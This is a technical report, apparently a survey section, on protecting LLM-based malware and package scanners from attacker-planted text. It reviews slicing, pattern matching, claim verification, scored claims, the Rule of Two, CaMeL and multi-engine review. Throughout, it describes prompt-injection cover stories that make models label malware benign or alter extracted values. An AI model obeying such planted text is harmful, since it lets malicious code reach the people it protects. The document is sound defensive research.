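| Design | Measured in a security tool? | Measured with planted text? |
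|---|---|---|
| Sending the model only selected code | Yes | No |
| Letting fixed patterns settle clear cases | Yes | No |
| Verifying signatures and vendor claims in ordinary code | No, only recommended for malware | No |
| Scoring the model's claims with fixed rules | Yes | Yes, but only with fixed text |
| Checking an agent's permissions and the origin of its evidence | Yes, on small synthetic programs | Yes |
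| Separating the model that plans from the model that reads | Mainly on simulated office tasks | Yes, on those tasks |
| Limiting an agent to two of three risky properties | Only in part, in code review | Only in part |
| Requiring agreement from a second engine | No, only recommended | No |
| Human review | Only its workload | No |

### Sending the model less of the attacker's text

A program that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere. Taint analysis follows data through a program from a "source", such as a function that reads stored settings, to a "sink", such as a function that runs a command or contacts a server. Taint-based slicing keeps the lines of code along that path and discards the rest.

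In *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model. Slicing cut the average package from 162,920 tokens to 403, and the median package from 3,594 to 228. The model found 72.9% of malicious packages from the slices, compared with 55.5% when given the full code in 500-token pieces. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 75.41% to 87.04%. Its precision and recall figures imply lower accuracies, about 70% and 83%, but a similar improvement.

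These results cover only packages that produced a slice. About 44% of the 2,600 malicious packages produced none, often because they disguised their code or assembled it while running. A tool that treated an empty slice as benign would catch only about 1,059 of the 2,600, or 41%. Sending every package with an empty slice to another check would be safer, but 57% of all packages, harmless and malicious, would need that check.

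Slicing should remove most planted comments, because comments don't carry data from a source to a sink. It won't remove a string that the program passes to a sensitive function, so an attacker could put a cover story there. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test planted text.

Another way to rely less on the model is to let fixed patterns settle the clear cases. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built PyGuard, a scanner for Python packages, in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. PyGuard describes code as a sequence of actions and compares the sequence with 304 known patterns. The pattern for a reverse shell, for example, is to open a connection and then redirect the program's input, output and error messages to it. When the researchers compiled the patterns, 278 appeared only in malicious code or only in harmless code, so a match with one of these decides the verdict. If a file matches both malicious and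 harmless patterns from this group, PyGuard calls it malicious. If it matches none of the 278, a model compares the code with similar known examples.

On 4,757 packages, PyGuard raised 2 false alarms and missed 19 malicious packages. GPT-4.1, the model inside PyGuard, raised 115 false alarms and missed 34 malicious packages when run without the patterns.

However, PyGuard also uses the model to turn code into a sequence of actions. Experts who checked 500 code samples found that the model got 92.2% of the sequences right and most of its errors were invented actions. If planted text made the model leave out an action, the sequence would no longer match the malicious pattern. Guo and colleagues tested disguised code but not this attack. An ordinary parser could list the actions without this risk, but would probably cope less well with disguised code.

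### Verifying claims in ordinary code

Some attacker-written text has to stay in the model's input because it may be useful evidence, but an ordinary program can check part of it before the model reads it. Choi and colleagues recommend this because warning the model to distrust a file's description of itself stopped only about half of their cover stories that had worked without the warning.

For a Windows file, the program can test the digital signature and compare the name on the certificate with the vendor named in the text. It can also compare the file's name, size and version with a database of that vendor's products. For Linux, it can check where a software package came from, if that information is available. The model would then receive each claim with its status:

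```
claim in the file:   "made by (a well-known security company)"
signature:           none
status of claim:     unverified
```

Choi and colleagues propose labeling each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. An unverified claim should count neither for nor against the file, while a contradicted one is evidence against it. This distinction matters because many harmless open-source tools have no signature. Even a verified claim only establishes who signed the program, not that it is safe, since attackers sometimes steal signing keys and genuine products can contain flaws.

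Log analysis could use the same method. If a log entry mentions an administrator's approval, a program can look for that approval in the company's own records, which the attacker can't write to. Few claims in code comments can be checked this way, because most have no such record.

Nobody has measured how much these checks would help against cover stories in malware, and the extractor that Choi and colleagues used doesn't produce the necessary fields. The closest evidence is Zscaler's test with a fake cryptocurrency site, in which no model called the fake site legitimate once it had the genuine one for comparison.

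### Scoring the model's claims with rules

A tool can also take the final verdict away from the model. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested this design in July and August 2026. Choi also led the cover-story study. The model reads an extract of the file and returns a list of claims, such as "the program restarts when the computer boots". It assigns each claim to one of eleven categories and gives it a severity from 1 to 5. An ordinary program then adds up the claims $c$:

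$$S=\sum_c w_c\,m_c.$$

The category weight $w_c$ is 2.2 for suspicious operating-system functions, 2.0 for signs of persistence and −1.5 for signs that the file is harmless, such as a known publisher. The multiplier $m_c$ rises with severity from 0.55 to 1.5. The pipeline labels a file benign if its score is below a threshold, malicious if it is at least twice the threshold, and suspicious in between. Choi set the threshold separately for each model, using 197 other files.

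An invented example shows what an attacker can still do. The threshold for the model GLM-5.2 is 3.025. Suppose the model reports suspicious functions at severity 4 and persistence at severity 3. The score is

$$2.2\times1.25+2.0\times1.0=4.75,$$

so the file is suspicious. If a cover story leads the model to add a known publisher at severity 5, the score falls by $1.5\times1.5=2.25$ to 2.5, and the file becomes benign. The rules limit the effect of a single false claim, but they can't tell that it is false. An operator could close this particular gap by subtracting points only for a signature that ordinary code has verified.

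Choi compared the scored claims with verdicts that the same models gave directly. The test used 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious, and each model received the same extracts for both methods. The table counts either "suspicious" or "malicious" as a correct verdict for malware and leaves out files for which either method gave no usable answer.

| Model | Accuracy of direct verdicts | Accuracy of scored claims | Difference in percentage points |
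|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |

Direct verdicts were more accurate for every model. Adjusting the thresholds with knowledge of the right answers didn't close the gap, but other categories or weights might. The high accuracies are weak evidence that the models understood the programs, because the malicious and harmless files also differed in simple ways. A small classifier given only five facts, such as processor type and file size, averaged 93.6% accuracy over malicious and harmless Windows files.

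Choi then altered the extracts of 182 files and tested three of the models again. Inserting instructions into the malicious files' strings had no clear overall effect on either method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the scored claims missed 28 of the 44 malicious files they had flagged before, compared with 5 of 75 for Gemma4-31B and none of 64 for GLM-5.2. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain most of Gemini's misses, because when Choi ran this method ten times on 59 unaltered files, only 13 of them ever switched between alert and no alert.

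Adding harmless-looking material reduced the share of malware that direct verdicts caught by 4.4 percentage points and had no clear effect on scored claims. Removing some of the technical indicators reduced the share caught by 10.0 points for direct verdicts and 29.2 points for scored claims. The planted instructions did not affect fixed rules that used no model, but on the full collection those rules caught only half of the Windows malware and none of the Linux malware. All of these tests used fixed text and changed the stored extracts, not the programs themselves.

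The advantage of scored claims is that they leave a record. Choi recomputed all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. An operator who discovers a new cover story could therefore stop counting the claims it exploits and rescore old files to find any that got through. MARS can also ask the model to check whether the evidence supports its claims, but Choi warns that the same model reading the same material may repeat its errors. In the tested version, this check didn't affect the verdict.

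### Keeping the model away from secrets and powerful tools

An agent can do damage beyond a wrong verdict. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a short test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

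An agent that needs all three shouldn't work on its own. A person, or some other reliable check, should approve what it does.

An AI security tool can rarely avoid reading untrustworthy input, so its designer usually has to choose between giving it access to secrets and letting it make changes or send data out. An agent that analyzes malware can run code and make changes on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. An agent that searches confidential logs should have no way to send data out. The AI code reviewers that exposed access keys on GitHub combined all three properties, since they read strangers' text, held keys and could post public comments.

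Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, an agent can browse the internet and then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems.

The rule does little to prevent wrong verdicts. Meta says it doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. But a false answer from a malware scanner may be all the attacker needs, and a scanner that holds no secrets can follow the rule and still let malware through.

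CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, puts a stronger barrier between hostile text and the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. One model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the plan needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the operator's policies. A plan for a reported phishing email might look like this:

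```
email  = read_reported_email(4711)
domain = extract(email, "domain of the fake login page")   # quarantined model
block(domain)                                              # policy check first
```

An instruction in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. But the instruction can change the extracted value, for example to the domain of an important supplier. The interpreter records that the value came from an untrusted email, so a policy can require approval before the company blocks the domain.

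Isolating the whole agent in a sandbox wouldn't give the same protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, planted text can still cause the agent to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can permit email in general but block that message because of where its contents came from.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo's simulated tasks, with comparable performance on ordinary work. It is less suited to security analysis. A reverse-engineering agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read, so nobody can write the full plan in advance. Also, when the quarantined model returns the verdict itself, a cover story can make that verdict false without changing the plan.

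Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their examples come from security operations. One policy requires the incident response team's approval before a computer is cut off from the network:

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolated}(h)\Rightarrow\text{approved}(h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the computer. A program called a model checker follows every path through the plan. If one path reaches isolation without approval, the planning model receives that path as a counterexample and has to repair the plan. Another policy requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes, which would rule out a plan that simply stops after a failed analysis. The method simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

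### Planted text as a warning sign

Most programs have no ordinary reason to contain text addressed to an AI analyst, so finding it is useful evidence. An agent can decode text as it works, so the tool has to search the decoded output as well as the original file. Fetterman doesn't account for this decoding when claiming that text addressed to an AI analyst is always detectable.

Even then, the search will miss most cover stories, but a missing or mismatched signature might expose them. An operator therefore needs to both search for planted text and verify claims, because the two methods catch different attacks.

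As with injection detectors, security research is a likely source of false alarms. A saved copy of Fetterman's article, for example, contains the FRUITSHELL comment in full. No published count shows how common these files are, but their frequency matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of incoming files are malicious, and that text addressed to AI analysts appears in one malicious file in 10,000 and one harmless file in a million. A file with such text then has about a 50% chance of being malicious. If research and test files raise the rate among harmless files to one in 100,000, that chance falls to about 9%.

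Context can separate many of these cases. Fetterman explains that the CAIRN toolkit treats a single trace, such as an AI provider's address, only as a sign that AI-related material is present. A message to AI analysts is more suspicious in a script that also opens a reverse shell than in a text file that nothing runs. But a tool shouldn't exempt a file because it is labeled as research, since malware can carry the same label.

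The warning sign should also never be enough by itself to classify a file as malicious. Otherwise, anyone who can get a comment into a competitor's open-source project could make scanners block the project.

### Combining engines

ESET advises that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and recommends several models, other kinds of analysis and human experts. ESET sells such services and gives no measurements. A second engine helps less if it makes mistakes on the same files as the first.

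Suppose planted text causes a model to miss 43% of malicious files, roughly Gemini's rate with the defensive prompt, and a second engine misses 20%. A file gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the share is

$$0.43\times0.20=8.6\%.$$

If the first engine also misses every file that the second one misses, the share is 20%, and adding the first engine to the second has gained nothing. For cases in between, the share is

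$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 14.5%. Out of 1,000 malicious files, 86 would get through with independent errors, 145 with this correlation and 200 in the worst case.

Two language models that read the same strings are unlikely to make independent errors, because both are exposed to the same cover story. They may also have learned from similar text, and planted text written for one model often works on another. Changing the model can help a great deal, as the results for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 showed, but an operator can't assume the errors are unrelated just because the models come from different companies.

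A conventional antivirus engine can also miss a file altered to deceive a model. When Choi and colleagues added their cover story to 50 malicious programs, Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of the 39 it had caught before. The added section and changed metadata altered file features that Defender's detection relied on, even though Defender doesn't interpret the story. The study doesn't report how many of these 10 also fooled Gemini, which an operator would need to know.

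A second engine is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as what the program does in a sandbox. In *MARS*, Choi tried adding sandbox observations for 20 selected files with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With scored claims, alerts on Windows malware rose from five to seven of seven files, but alerts on Linux malware fell from six to five of seven. The analysis took about three to four minutes per file. Sandbox records also contain names and messages that the attacker chose, which can still mislead a model that summarises them.

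If any engine can raise an alert on its own, each extra engine adds false alarms. Two engines with independent false alarm rates of 5% and 2% have a combined rate of 6.9%. An operator can measure both missed malware and false alarms by running the engines on the same altered malware and harmless files and counting how often they fail together.

### What people should review

People can check only a small share of what these tools process. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that older package scanners left analysts with more than 4,000 false alarms a week. At five minutes each, that is about 330 hours of work, or more than eight full-time jobs. When the team ran PyGuard on 8,249 new Python packages over three months, it flagged only 233, or about 18 a week. The researchers checked all 233 by hand and reported 219 as malicious. They don't say how many malicious packages PyGuard missed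 among the other 8,016.

Checking a random sample of benign verdicts is a poor way to find such misses. If one benign verdict in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 200 of them has only an 18% chance of finding even one error:

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx18\%.$$

Reviewers will find more if they concentrate on files where engines disagree, where a claim failed verification, or where a mistake would do serious damage. They need the underlying evidence as well as the model's summary, because the summary may repeat the attacker's false explanation. Meta warns that people sometimes approve requests without reading them, so a confirmation button alone is a weak safeguard. ESET adds that attackers could steer an agent towards actions that need approval, to gain time while the agent waits.

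The simplest way to limit a false benign verdict is to let the model raise the severity of an alert but never lower it:

```
final_severity = max(severity_from_other_checks, severity_from_model)
```

If the model can't dismiss alerts on its own, an attacker who deceives it still has to get past the other checks. But dismissing false alarms is one of the main reasons companies buy triage agents. An operator might let the model close minor alerts that are easy to reopen, and require independent evidence for more serious decisions.

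A model's benign verdict should never be enough on its own to release a file from quarantine, add a program to a list of trusted software, or close an incident on an important system. It also shouldn't be enough to admit a new package to a company's build system or run an unknown program on a machine that holds passwords. These decisions are hard to reverse once the attacker's code has run. Drastic action against a supposedly malicious file or computer needs a separate check too, because planted text can make harmless things look dangerous.
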